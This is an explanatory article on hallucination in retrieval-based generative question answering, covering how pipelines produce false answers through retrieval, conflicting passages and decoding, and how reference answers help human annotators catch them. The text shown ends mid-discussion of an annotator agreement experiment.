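# Hallucination in retrieval-based generative question answering, and the use of reference answers to catch it

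## What is retrieval-based generative question answering, and what counts as a hallucination?

In retrieval-based generative question answering (GenQA), a system searches a large body of text, such as Wikipedia or the web, and a language model writes a new answer from the results. Ordinary search returns documents, and extractive question answering copies a phrase or sentence from existing text. Because GenQA produces new wording, the answer can fit the question closely, but it can also be fluent and false, which researchers call hallucination.

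One response to hallucination is to change the model. Another is to leave the model unchanged and show evaluators a trusted answer next to each of the system's answers, so that they notice the false ones. How well this works depends on what the evaluators count as an error and where in the system the error began.

### From a search to a written sentence

In *Answer Generation for Retrieval-based Question Answering Systems*, Hsu, Lind and colleagues (2021) describe the simplest version, a three-stage system they built at Amazon Alexa.

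The retriever finds documents. For one of their test sets, Hsu and colleagues fetched 500 pages per question from an index of more than 100 million. For a question q and each sentence c in those documents, the sentence ranker then estimates p(q, c), the probability that c is a good answer to q. The sentences with the highest probabilities become the candidate sentences. The generator, a language model, takes the question followed by the five best candidates and writes one new answer. It builds that answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using a set of probabilities to choose each one. This process is called decoding.

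An older design, answer sentence selection, stops after the ranker and returns the sentence with the highest p(q, c). Its answers can be accurate but unnatural in conversation. For the question "What year did Isaac Newton die?", the top-ranked sentence described Newton as an English physicist and mathematician, with his dates of birth and death in brackets. The generator instead wrote "Isaac Newton died in 1727."

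A generator can also combine sentences. For the question of how a water pump works, the ranker found five sentences about pumps, none of which answered it well. From these the generator produced "A water pump is a device that moves fluids by mechanical action." This is closer to a definition than an explanation, but Hsu and colleagues count it as correct. They suggest that the model drew on knowledge from its training, such as the fact that water is a fluid. Because a generator can go beyond its candidate sentences in this way, it can also hallucinate. A selector can return the wrong sentence, but only one that exists in the documents.

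Hsu and colleagues found that the extra stage improved accuracy. On the test questions of WikiQA, a set of search queries paired with Wikipedia sentences, accuracy rose from 61.0% with selection to 88.5% with generation. On a second set, ASNQ, it rose from 69.0% to 90.5%. These results are from 2021, for a model with 770 million parameters, and are now of historical interest. An answer counted as correct only if it was factually correct, sounded natural and could be understood without further information, so part of the gain is in style. The generator's WikiQA score is based on 100 questions, and only one person judged each answer.

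On ASNQ, the ranker placed at least one good sentence among the five candidates for 87.9% of the questions, yet the generator answered 90.5% correctly. It therefore answered some questions correctly without a good candidate. It may have pieced those answers together from poor candidates or supplied them from what it learned in training, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

Later work found a smaller advantage. Muller, Soldaini and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Lingual Open-Domain Question Answering with Answer Sentence Generation*, extended the design to Arabic, Bengali, English, Japanese and Russian. Generation beat selection in English, 43.6% to 39.0%, but lost in Japanese, 64.3% to 70.4%. The generator also depends heavily on the stages before it. Replacing the retrieved candidates with the passage known to contain the answer raised English accuracy from 43.6% to 68.5%.

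Early pipelines searched once per question. According to *ITER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), current research agents issue a series of queries, read the results and search again before writing an answer. Among consumer products, Google's search features run several related queries at once, while OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes rewriting a question into one or more targeted queries. Anthropic leaves the choice of when to search to its model Claude, which cites sources in its final response.

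### False answers and unsupported answers

"Hallucination" can mean either output that the source text does not support or output that is wrong about the world, and much confusion comes from mixing up the two. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces how the word moved from the first meaning to the second. Researchers in machine translation first used it for translations unrelated to the source text. In work on summarization, it came to cover anything in a summary that the document did not support, even if it was true. As language models improved, many authors began to use it for fluent statements that are wrong about the world, regardless of what document the model was given.

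An answer is factually correct if what it says is true, and faithful if a given text, such as a retrieved passage, supports it. An answer can have either property without the other, as the Newton question shows. The top left cell of the table contains the real case from Hsu and colleagues, and the other three cases are invented.

| | Faithful to the passage | Not faithful to the passage |
|---|---|---|
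| Factually correct | The passage gives 20 March 1727 as the date of death. Answer: "Isaac Newton died in 1727." | The passage gives only the date of birth. Answer: "Isaac Newton died in 1727." |
| Factually incorrect | The passage has a misprint, 1772. Answer: "Isaac Newton died in 1772." | The passage gives 20 March 1727 as the date of death. Answer: "Isaac Newton died in 1737." |

Everyone would call the bottom right answer a hallucination, and Muller and colleagues print a real example. Their system was asked in Japanese when Gregory of Tours, a sixth-century bishop, was born. The top-ranked sentence was about Pope Gregory XIV, who was born on 11 February 1535. One version of the generator gave that date as the answer, which is roughly a thousand years too late. The date came from the retrieved sentence, but the generator wrongly applied it to Gregory of Tours.

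Researchers disagree about whether the off-diagonal cells count as hallucinations. In an example from Liu and colleagues that resembles the top right cell, a model reads a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, it replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might accept it because it is true. Liu and colleagues want researchers to state, for every evaluation, what they treat as the truth and which source takes priority when two conflict. This would stop people from comparing hallucination rates that measure different things, though it does not settle which answer about Holmes is better.

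In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) divide unfaithful answers into intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, and extrinsic ones, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. They note that extrinsic content can be true and even useful, since it may add background that the source lacks. For generative question answering, they found no standard definition of hallucination at the time. Most of the work they surveyed took world knowledge as the source, which makes it hard to tell an unfaithful answer from a false one.

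Models sometimes give answers that their passage doesn't fully support, even when it is the right passage. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023) tested four models on questions with the right passage supplied. Human annotators judged 544 of the responses and found 85.3% fully supported by the passage, 9% partially and 5.7% not at all. The partially supported responses tended to follow the passage's wording closely but change a detail or two, an error that a quick reader could easily miss.

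Recent evaluations score correctness and faithfulness separately. *Orbit AI* (2026), a test of question-answering agents for businesses, measures correctness against the expected answer and faithfulness against the evidence available to the model. A response that admits to missing evidence can therefore be faithful but incorrect if the question was answerable. *WinSyn* (2026) includes a prompt for a language model to score faithfulness claim by claim. A supported claim earns one point, a partially supported claim half a point and an unsupported claim nothing, and the score is the total divided by the number of claims. An answer with two supported claims, one partially supported and one unsupported would score 2.5 / 4, or about 0.63. Common knowledge and trivially true statements automatically count as supported, but the model checks every other claim only against the retrieved text, so an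 answer made up entirely of errors faithfully repeated from that text would score 1.

### What annotators compare an answer with

The property an annotator checks in a generated answer depends on the text they compare it with, and two kinds of text are easy to confuse. A source passage is part of a document from which a person or system draws an answer. A reference answer is an answer fixed in advance and trusted as correct.

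To make their reference answers, Muller and colleagues took questions paired with Wikipedia passages from TyDiQA, an existing collection of questions, and paid crowdworkers to write a full answer to each question from its passage. The answer had to agree with the passage and make sense to someone who had seen neither the passage nor the question. For "What do pallid sturgeons eat?" the written answer was "Pallid sturgeons eat various species of insects and fish depending on the seasons." TyDiQA had no short extract that answered this question, so without the written answer an annotator would have had to work out the answer from the passage.

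Comparing a generated answer with the reference tests whether the answer is correct, provided that the reference is right, but not whether it is faithful to the documents the generator was given. The retriever may not find the passage the reference was based on. If the generator ignored five useless documents and supplied the sturgeon's diet from memory, its answer would still match the reference.

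Marks are of little use if another annotator would have given different ones, so researchers also measure agreement. Raw agreement is misleading here, because two people who marked answers at random would still agree some of the time. Kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The numerator is the annotators' agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is what that would be if they agreed on everything. Kappa is therefore the share of the possible improvement over chance that they achieved. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, as *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates chance agreement for two annotators by multiplying their shares for each category and adding up the products.

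Suppose two annotators each mark the same 100 answers. Each calls 80 of them correct and 20 incorrect, and they give the same mark to 84. Their expected agreement by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so kappa is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5. Kappa is much lower than the raw agreement of 84% because annotators who both call most answers correct will often agree by chance. If each had instead called half the answers correct, chance agreement would be 0.5, and the same 84% would give a kappa of 0.68.

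This is Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators. Muller and colleagues used a version for larger groups, Fleiss' kappa, which takes the share of annotator pairs that agree on each answer and averages it over all answers. Both versions measure only consistency, so annotators who all believe the same plausible falsehood about Gregory of Tours will agree perfectly even though they are wrong.

### The case for catching errors in evaluation

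In their ethics statement, Muller and colleagues name two ways a GenQA system can do harm when it answers questions. First, the candidate sentences may be bad because they come from web documents. To reduce that risk, they used only Wikipedia, which vandals can edit but which is much better than unvetted web text. Second, the system may hallucinate, which they say happens during decoding. They did not try to fix this by changing how the generator is trained, built or decoded. Instead, they write, they always show annotators a reference answer, so that hallucinations that lead to factually incorrect answers "can be properly caught during evaluation."

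The wording covers only hallucinations that make an answer false (the bottom right cell of the table). A true answer with no support in the retrieved text would pass, and Muller and colleagues do not suggest otherwise.

Even so, the statement makes two assumptions that need testing. It attributes hallucinations to decoding, but retrieval also seems to contribute. The generator that misdated Gregory of Tours had been given a sentence about the wrong Gregory, and English accuracy rose by 25 points when the generator was given the right passage. The statement also assumes that annotators will recognise a false answer when they can see a reference answer. Leaving the generator unchanged also has a drawback that no evaluation can remove, because users ask questions for which nobody has written a reference answer.

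## How does a false answer form while the model writes it?

An error can begin well before the generator writes a wrong word, because the probabilities used in decoding depend on the candidate sentences and on what the model learned in training. Muller and colleagues, by contrast, attribute hallucinations to decoding.

### How the generator chooses its words

At each step, the generator assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question Q, the candidates C and the tokens it has already written. The probability of a whole answer A is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, a₁ to aₙ. This is the formula in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026), written out in full:

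P(A | Q, C) = P(a₁ | Q, C) × P(a₂ | a₁, Q, C) × … × P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁, Q, C)

If the three tokens of a short answer have probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the probability of the answer is their product, 0.36. This number measures how likely the wording is to follow the question and candidates, based on patterns in the training data, not whether the answer is true. Likely continuations are often true because most training and retrieved text is accurate, but the most probable sentence can still be false.

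The generator can't score every possible answer, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion sequences of just two tokens. Decoding therefore needs a search method, and three are common.

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, which is fast but can miss the most probable sequence. Suppose an answer can open with token X (probability 0.5) or token Y (0.4), and that the best continuation has a probability of 0.4 after X and 0.9 after Y. Greedy decoding takes X and produces a sequence with a probability of 0.20, although the best sequence starting with Y has a probability of 0.36.

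Beam search keeps several partial answers and compares the products of their token probabilities so far. With a beam of two, it would keep both X and Y and return the more probable sequence. Beam search finds more probable sentences than greedy decoding, but this improves accuracy only when the more probable sentence is the true one. Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same question can produce different answers on different runs.

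All three methods also treat different spellings of one answer as different strings. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose answer is St Basil's Cathedral. The model put a total probability of 0.501 on tokens that could begin the right answer, but split it mainly among "Saint" (0.244), "C" (0.131) and "St" (0.115). Greedy decoding chose "Mos", which begins a different answer, because it was the most probable single token at 0.312. Sampling from the same probabilities would have picked one of the correct first tokens about half the time.

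### How the wrong Gregory's birthday entered the answer

Muller and colleagues' multilingual generator, a single model for all five languages, wrote in Japanese, "Gregory of Tours was born on February 11, 1535." That is the birthday of Pope Gregory XIV.

The table shows one way this could have happened. The probabilities are invented, and for simplicity the table treats each word of the English translation as a token.

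| Text so far | Continuation chosen | Probability | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing yet) | Gregory of Tours was born | 0.80 | all other openings | 0.20 |
| … was born | on | 0.60 | in | 0.30 |
| … born on | February | 0.70 | November | 0.10 |
| … on February | 11 | 0.98 | 12 | 0.01 |
| … February 11, | 1535 | 0.95 | 538 | 0.01 |

The opening repeats the question, which is a safe way to start a full-sentence answer. After "on", the sentence needs a date, and "February" gets a high probability because the top candidate has a birth date right next to the name Gregory. The generator then copies "11" and "1535", which are almost certain because they follow "February" in the candidate.

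The false sentence has a probability of 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.31. Muller and colleagues mark 30 November 538 as the correct date. If "30" has a probability of 0.60 after "November" and "538" then has a probability of 0.50, the true sentence has a probability of 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.50, or about 0.014, which makes the false answer roughly 22 times as probable. With these numbers, greedy decoding would return the false date, and a better search for the most probable sentence would not favor the true one either.

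An answer selection system would have returned the sentence about the pope. That is also a wrong answer, but it names Gregory XIV, so a reader can see that it is about someone else. The generator dropped the pope's name, so its sentence looks like a direct answer and the reader can't see the mix-up.

A cross-lingual version of the generator, which received candidates in several languages, produced the correct date. Muller and colleagues explain that the top-ranked sentences in the question's language lacked the right information, but it was available in another language.

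A bad top candidate doesn't always lead to a bad answer, though. For a Bengali question about when Justin Drew Bieber was born, the ranker's first choice was a sentence about Matthew Hayden, an Australian cricketer born on 29 October 1971. The generator still gave Bieber's correct birth date, 1 March 1994, which it may have found in a lower-ranked candidate or learned in training. Unlike the two Gregories, Hayden and Bieber don't share a name. Two examples can't establish that this difference matters, but a much larger experiment suggests that it does.

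### A detail borrowed from a similar document

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how often models take an answer from a true passage about the wrong thing. They wrote 959 multiple-choice questions, some of which ask for the minimum wage in a US state on a particular date. For these, the model might receive a true statement about the same state in a different year. Other passages concern a different place, or a different person or thing with the same name. The five options include the right answer, the wrong answer that the passage suggests and "insufficient information".

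The researchers tested six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They counted only the questions each model had answered correctly without a passage, so that any new error would come from the passage. When given a misleading passage, the models gave the wrong answer it suggested in 29.3% of cases.

The rates behind that average varied widely. Five of the six models had rates between 16.4% and 26.1%, but OLMo-2-13B had 72.8%. Results varied even more with the kind of mismatch. One set of passages about the wrong location misled the models in 7.6% of cases, while passages about a different entity with the same name misled them in 73.6%. The Gregory error is a same-name mismatch. However, all the same-name questions came from one dataset, so its wording may account for some of the difference.

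Failing to detect the mismatch explains only part of the problem. In a separate test on 200 of the questions, Wang and colleagues asked the models whether each passage applied to its question. The models correctly labelled 62.4% of the misleading passages as not applicable. Even when a model had labelled a misleading passage correctly, it still chose the wrong answer the passage suggested 20.3% of the time.

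When the researchers added the right passage, the error rate fell from 29.2% to 0.9%. Finding the right text may not prevent borrowing as reliably with real documents, because each test passage was a single claim that stated its year, place or subject explicitly. Real documents are longer and may differ from one another only in a date at the top of the page.

A vendor's study published in November 2026 used documents of that kind. Its author, Ben Faircloth, leads AI strategy and research at Seekr, which sells AI software to businesses. According to the trade-press report *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026), Seekr gave two models 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements under three conditions.

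| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| Whatever a search of all the statements returned (answered questions only) | 37.1% | 30.4% |

The second row shows errors that remain after retrieval has succeeded. On the 80 questions, Llama gave eight more wrong answers than in the first row and Qwen gave four more, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The drop in the third row is much larger, but most of it came from retrieving the wrong record, according to the study.

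Seekr used attribution, a method of tracking which source shaped each answer, to conclude that the models had found the right record but answered from another. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Its *Context attribution* documents a product feature that identifies which retrieved sources influenced a response, and a Seekr white paper urges businesses to make control over sources a condition of buying AI software. Anyone can check the accuracy figures against the Treasury's public statements, but the explanation for the errors depends on Seekr's own method.

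### Conflicting candidates

When two candidates contradict each other, the generator may follow one without mentioning the other, or combine them into an answer that neither supports.

Wang and colleagues tested the first possibility by copying each correct passage and replacing only the answer with a wrong one. When the models saw both versions, they chose the right answer in 77.1% of cases, the false passage's answer in 21.0% and "insufficient information" in 1.7%, so a direct contradiction almost never led them to withhold an answer.

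The models gave the false passage's answer 3.9% of the time when the true passage came first and 38.1% of the time when the false passage did. The passages followed the question in the prompt, so the experiment can't separate the effect of coming first from the effect of being closest to the question. Amazon's GenQA design also puts the candidates after the question. If the effect carries over to such systems, a false sentence would do the most damage when the ranker scores it highest, because the highest-scoring sentence goes first.

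A multiple-choice test can't show merging, because each option is a single answer. *Fin-RATE* (2026), a benchmark that uses US company filings, describes two cases. In one, a model compared two companies, Houston and CADIZ, and credited CADIZ with Houston's improved liquidity, although CADIZ's cash position had worsened. It also mixed figures from 2021 into an analysis of 2020. In the other, a model found the right two percentages, 70% and 65%, but assigned each to the wrong year. An annotator who checked only whether the figures appear in the filing would miss this error. These two cases don't show how common merging is.

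*LIT-RAGBench* (2026) tests generators on retrieved text. In every task with contradictory evidence, Claude Sonnet 4 detected the inconsistency and correctly declined to answer. Many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest.

### Memory against the retrieved text

A generator can also answer from its training instead of the retrieved text. In MisleadQA, models that saw only a false passage kept their original answer in about 18% of cases and adopted the passage's answer in 75.4%.

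Wang and colleagues counted only questions that the models could answer correctly without help, so a model that kept its original answer in this experiment was correct, though unfaithful to the passage. The same behaviour would cause an error if the passage were right and the training data out of date. For example, a model trained before an election might name the previous mayor even though the retrieved article names the new one. The 18% therefore measures how often models keep their original answer when a passage contradicts it, and the rate at which this makes answers false could be quite different.

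The outcome may depend partly on how implausible the text looks. *MemToC* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between a model's memory and the output of its tools, varies plausibility when it replaces correct answers with wrong ones of the same type. For a question about a person, a "near" replacement was born within 45 years of the right person, and a "far" replacement was born 150 to 600 years away or came from a different country. The benchmark leaves out very famous people so that a model won't reject a replacement just because the name is so prominent. Gregory XIV was born 997 years after Gregory of Tours, a larger gap than even the "far" range allows, yet Muller and colleagues' generator still used his date.

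A model can also store a fact during training and fail to produce it when asked. *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a study by Google Research and the Technion in Israel, calls this a recall failure, as opposed to an encoding failure, where the model never stored the fact. Dickson (2026) reports the study's main results in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts*. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts tested, but failed to recall about a third without extra reasoning. Reasoning before answering recovered up to 65% of the facts that the models could not recall directly. A model may therefore follow a false passage even when it has stored the correct fact, because it fails to recall that fact while writing the answer.

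### A gap filled by a guess

If the candidates don't contain the answer and the model can't recall it, the accurate response is to say so. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked inside models to find out why they often guess instead.

Before a model writes its first token, it gives every token a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. The researchers divided the vocabulary into tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know", and all other tokens. They then calculated a margin:

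Δ = (highest score of any answering token) − (highest score of any abstaining token)

A positive margin means that the model is more likely to start with an answer than an abstention. For one unanswerable question, a Qwen model had a margin of 3.25. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the answering token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as the abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched whether the models then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

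Nguyen and colleagues tested ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three collections. In the collection most like a failed search, the unanswerable questions need several documents, one of which is missing. Another pairs questions with passages that don't answer them, and the third includes questions that nobody can answer definitively. On average, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

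The models' scores contained information about which questions were unanswerable. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the margin was higher for the answerable one about 81% of the time. To find out why the models still guessed so often on unanswerable questions, the researchers split the margin into contributions from the model's internal components. A small group, typically about 5% of the components, causally affected whether the model answered or abstained. Components that promote answering were concentrated in the earlier layers, while those that promote abstention acted mostly in later layers and were often too weak to reverse the total already built up in favor of answering.

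The researchers checked this by changing the strength of the components. When they amplified the abstention group by up to three times, the models answered fewer of the unanswerable questions (19.7%, down from 29.6%) but also declined more of the answerable ones (41.5%, up from 32.0%). Some guesses remained even when the researchers amplified the group a thousandfold. The study is good evidence about this one kind of failure, but it does not cover wrong answers to questions that the text does answer.

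Retrieval can make guessing harder to avoid, because a failed search usually still returns something. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) puts the same question to small models under four conditions:

- five passages that support the answer
- three supporting passages and two "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't contain the answer
- only hard negatives
- one fluent but misleading passage and four hard negatives

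Instructing models to abstain does not solve hallucination when the context is misleading. In *LIT-RAGBench*, too, many models responded to insufficient evidence with content that fitted the context but had no support in it. Most models abstained when a retrieved passage was cut short, but they often hallucinated when the question was ambiguous and general knowledge suggested a likely answer. Nguyen and colleagues also point out that training and evaluation tend to reward guessing over abstention.

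### A wrong token that later tokens build on

Every factor in the formula depends on the tokens before it, so an early choice changes all the later probabilities. Once the invented Gregory answer contains "February", the model can't give the correct date unless it corrects itself.

Yeom and colleagues studied these early choices by asking nine instruction-tuned models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, 3,000 short questions each without any retrieved text. For every wrong answer, they added up the probabilities the model had given to all possible first tokens of the correct answer. The total was at least 0.2 in 16% to 47% of the wrong answers, and this share increased with model size.

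These results do not show that the largest models had the right answer available in nearly half of their errors. In about four fifths of these cases, the model started with a correct token and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Levine" instead of Adam Smith. A high probability for "Adam" could mean that Smith was a likely answer, but it could equally mean that Levine was the likely answer from the start. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. Cases like St Basil's Cathedral are clearer, because the first token belonged to a different answer even though the correct one had substantial probability. These made up only 2.9% to 10.2% of all wrong answers.

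In those clearer cases, the larger instruction-tuned models also gave the wrong token a higher probability, averaging 0.57 in the largest Qwen model compared with 0.31 in the smallest. In models without instruction tuning, the average stayed close to 0.3 at every size. A high probability on the first token is therefore poor evidence that the answer is right.

*Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) found that the same prompt could produce a true answer in one run and a false answer in another, with the two diverging at the first generated token. The researchers then copied internal activations from one run into the other. Activations from a false run turned a true answer false in 87.5% of cases, while those from a true run corrected a false answer in only 33.3%. Control interventions had an effect in 10.4% to 12.5% of cases. Corrections worked better when the researchers sustained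 the intervention for longer, which suggests that making an answer false is easier than correcting it.

A correct first token does not guarantee a correct answer. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) edited models' internal states at the first decoding step, using questions the models had answered wrongly. The edit produced the right first token in 82.7% to 92.5% of these cases, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5% to 38.0%.

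The same dependence extends beyond a single sentence in research agents that search repeatedly. *SoK* (2026), a review of such systems, warns that a false claim in an intermediate step can become part of the context for the next search. The agent may then retrieve text that fits the error.

### Separating the generator's errors from the retriever's

Muller and colleagues compared retrieved candidates with the "gold" passage, which is known to contain the answer. The comparison gives an idea of how much error comes from the earlier stages. The table shows the multilingual generator's accuracy in all five languages.

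| Question language | Gold passage | Retrieved candidates | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 74.9% | 72.7% | 2.2 |
| Bengali | 84.3% | 76.5% | 7.8 |
| English | 65.3% | 37.4% | 27.9 |
| Japanese | 76.8% | 65.5% | 11.3 |
| Russian | 76.6% | 66.7% | 9.9 |

In English, the generator lost 27.9 points when it had to rely on retrieved candidates. Muller and colleagues reasonably conclude that a better retriever or ranker could bring a large improvement. But even when the generator had the right passage, annotators rejected about a third of its English answers (accuracy is the share of favourable votes from three annotators per answer). Retrieval can't explain those rejections, but they may not all be hallucinations, since an answer can also be incomplete or garbled, and annotators make mistakes.

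The difference between the columns is an imperfect measure of the retriever's errors. A gold passage contains the answer and also comes without competing sentences. In Seekr's test, adding similar documents lowered the score by 5 to 10 points even though the right document was still included. Some of the 27.9 points may likewise come from a generator that fails to pick out the right sentence among wrong ones. The reference answers also came from the gold passages, which favours a generator that is given those passages.

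The retriever had the correct document among its top 100 for 66.9% of the English questions and 70.7% of the Arabic ones. Those rates are close, but the loss was 27.9 points in English and only 2.2 in Arabic, so the difference must come largely from the steps after document retrieval or from the questions themselves. The ranker may have done worse in English, or other Arabic pages may also have contained the answers. Muller and colleagues caution against comparing accuracy between languages because the questions differ in difficulty.

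In their separate English test on MS MARCO, a collection of questions with passages and human-written answers, the generator reached 77.9% accuracy with English passages, while a closed-book model, which received only the question, reached 21.0%. The passages clearly supplied much of what the generator needed, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure how many correct answers came from the text rather than memory. The generator may copy an answer it could also have recalled, or recall one that the passage contains. The closed-book figure also comes from a small 2021 model. The recall results for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 suggest that a current model would score much higher from the question alone, though those results come from different questions.

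In the same test, Muller and colleagues machine-translated the passages before giving them to the generator. Accuracy was 70.5% with German passages but only 31.4% with passages in Arabic, Japanese or Korean, which is 46.5 points below the English result. Retrieval can't explain that drop, because the underlying passages were the same each time. Either the translation lost the answer, or the generator failed to use an answer that was in its input.

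## How does a reference answer help annotators catch a false answer?

Muller and colleagues' accuracy figures come from people's votes, so they are only as reliable as the voters' ability to recognise a false sentence. The false answer "Gregory of Tours was born on February 11, 1535" is grammatical and specific, and it answers the question directly. A person who has never heard of Gregory has no reason to reject it unless they look him up or a reference answer shows them the right date.

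### Making and using the references

Muller and colleagues called their set of reference answers GEN-TyDiQA. Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the answers. For each question, one worker wrote an answer from the accompanying Wikipedia passage, or wrote "no answer" if the passage didn't settle the question. Each answer had to make sense on its own, so workers couldn't write just "yes" or "no".

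Five workers then read the question, the passage and the new answer, and judged separately whether the answer was correct, complete and self-contained. The researchers kept the answer only if at least three workers approved it on each criterion.

This process produced 2,686 references: 859 in Arabic, 595 in Russian, 593 in English, 550 in Japanese and 89 in Bengali. They cover 79.5% of the English questions but only 52.6% of the Russian ones. The questions with references may be easier to mark than the rest, because each has a short answer that most checkers accepted. The rule can keep a reference even if two of the five checkers thought it was wrong.

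To evaluate a system, the researchers showed three workers the reference next to the generated answer, and each voted on whether the generated answer was correct. Accuracy is the share of favourable votes, so four answers with 3, 3, 1 and 0 favourable votes would give 7/12, or 58%. This measure doesn't decide whether each answer is correct, so a false answer that one worker accepts still counts as a third of a correct answer.

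### What a reference costs

Muller and colleagues paid $0.50 for writing an answer, $0.15 for each check and $0.10 for each vote, so the basic costs are:

- reference attempted: $0.50 + 5 × $0.15 = $1.25
- generated answer marked: 3 × $0.10 = $0.30

A usable reference costs more than $1.25 because many attempts fail. If workers attempted every question, the coverage rates imply they made about 4,040 attempts to produce the 2,686 references. Those attempts would cost roughly $5,050, or $1.88 per usable reference, before any fees to Amazon. The true figure may be a little lower, since an attempt that ended in "no answer" may not have needed five checks.

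The researchers pay for a reference once and can use it to mark every system they test. If they use each reference in n evaluations, each marked answer costs $1.88/n + $0.30.

| Evaluations using each reference | Reference cost per answer | Voting cost per answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.88 | $0.30 | $2.18 |
| 7 | $0.27 | $0.30 | $0.57 |
| 34 | $0.06 | $0.30 | $0.36 |

Muller and colleagues ran 34 system evaluations, which covered about 20,000 generated answers and cost about $6,000 in votes. No reference was used in all 34, because the evaluations covered five languages and some used MS MARCO, which already had human-written answers. Dividing 20,000 answers by 2,686 references gives about seven uses per reference, so the middle row is closest to what happened. The real number is somewhat lower, because the 20,000 include the MS MARCO answers.

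### Why a reference should help

When a false answer is fluent, nothing in the wording shows that it is false, so an annotator must already know the fact or look it up. A reference answer lets the annotator compare two short texts instead, which takes less time and knowledge.

There is good evidence that annotators can't tell from an answer's wording that it is false, and some evidence that the wording misleads them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides either cautiously or assertively. Crowdworkers, who did not see these instructions, marked whether each response contained a factual error. The researchers also carefully checked 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rate.

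| Instruction to the model | Responses with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive responses, while the crowdworkers found the fewest there. Crowdworkers reported errors about 57% as often as the researchers did in cautious text, but only 9% as often in assertive text. The exact ratios are uncertain because the researchers describe their own marks as a useful estimate, not a strictly unbiased one, but bias in those marks alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

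Another part of the experiment suggests that annotators' general impression of a response affects how they judge its facts. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed annotators a response that the model had written for a different request. Being off topic did not make its facts less accurate, and the instructions asked annotators to judge factual errors regardless of the request. Annotators still marked these responses as factually wrong more often. Similarly, they might overlook factual errors in a fluent answer that fits the question.

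None of these annotators had a reference answer. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they still reported far fewer errors than the researchers. Pay may explain part of the difference. Workers received £0.60 for checking two responses, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker spent less than three minutes checking both responses for seven kinds of error, which left little time to look things up.

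Prior knowledge seems to matter too. In *Annotating Hallucinations in Question-Answering using Rewriting*, described more fully below, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people to correct false answers with the help of Google or GPT-4o. Participants from outside computer science deleted about 25% more text as false than the computer scientists. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that most of the first group came from the humanities and knew more about the history and art in the questions. The result fits the idea that unaided marking depends on who does it, though people who delete more text aren't necessarily right more often.

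The remaining premise is that comparing is easier than searching. Muller and colleagues timed themselves on 100 samples to set fair pay, and estimated that an annotator with a reference could mark one answer every 24 seconds. Participants in the rewriting study took about four minutes per answer. They also had to type a correction, but the gap is large enough that some of it is probably time spent looking things up.

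Comparing an answer with a reference answer can still require expertise: annotators may need training to recognise that two algebraic expressions are equal, though not to see that two dates differ. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025), which studied models' solutions to mathematics problems, recruited students from a master's program in science and engineering to mark each solution using the question and a reference answer. The study also used GPT-4o mini to mark answers in bulk, and its marks matched the human ones in 90.9% to 94.8% of cases. The researchers considered the human marks more reliable and advised caution with GPT-4o mini's.

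### The agreement experiment

Muller and colleagues tested the effect of a reference directly by having annotators mark the answers of their English-only generator with and without one. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for groups, rose from 0.139 to 0.507. (The second figure is 0.5017 in the paper's text and 0.5071 in its table, probably because of a typing error.) The share of answers on which all annotators agreed rose from 16.43% to 55.25%, and the share on which at least four agreed rose from 55.00% to 85.36%.

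"At least four" implies that five or more people marked each answer, compared with three in the ordinary evaluations. If there were exactly five, they must have split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2 on each answer, and the published percentages show how often each split occurred.

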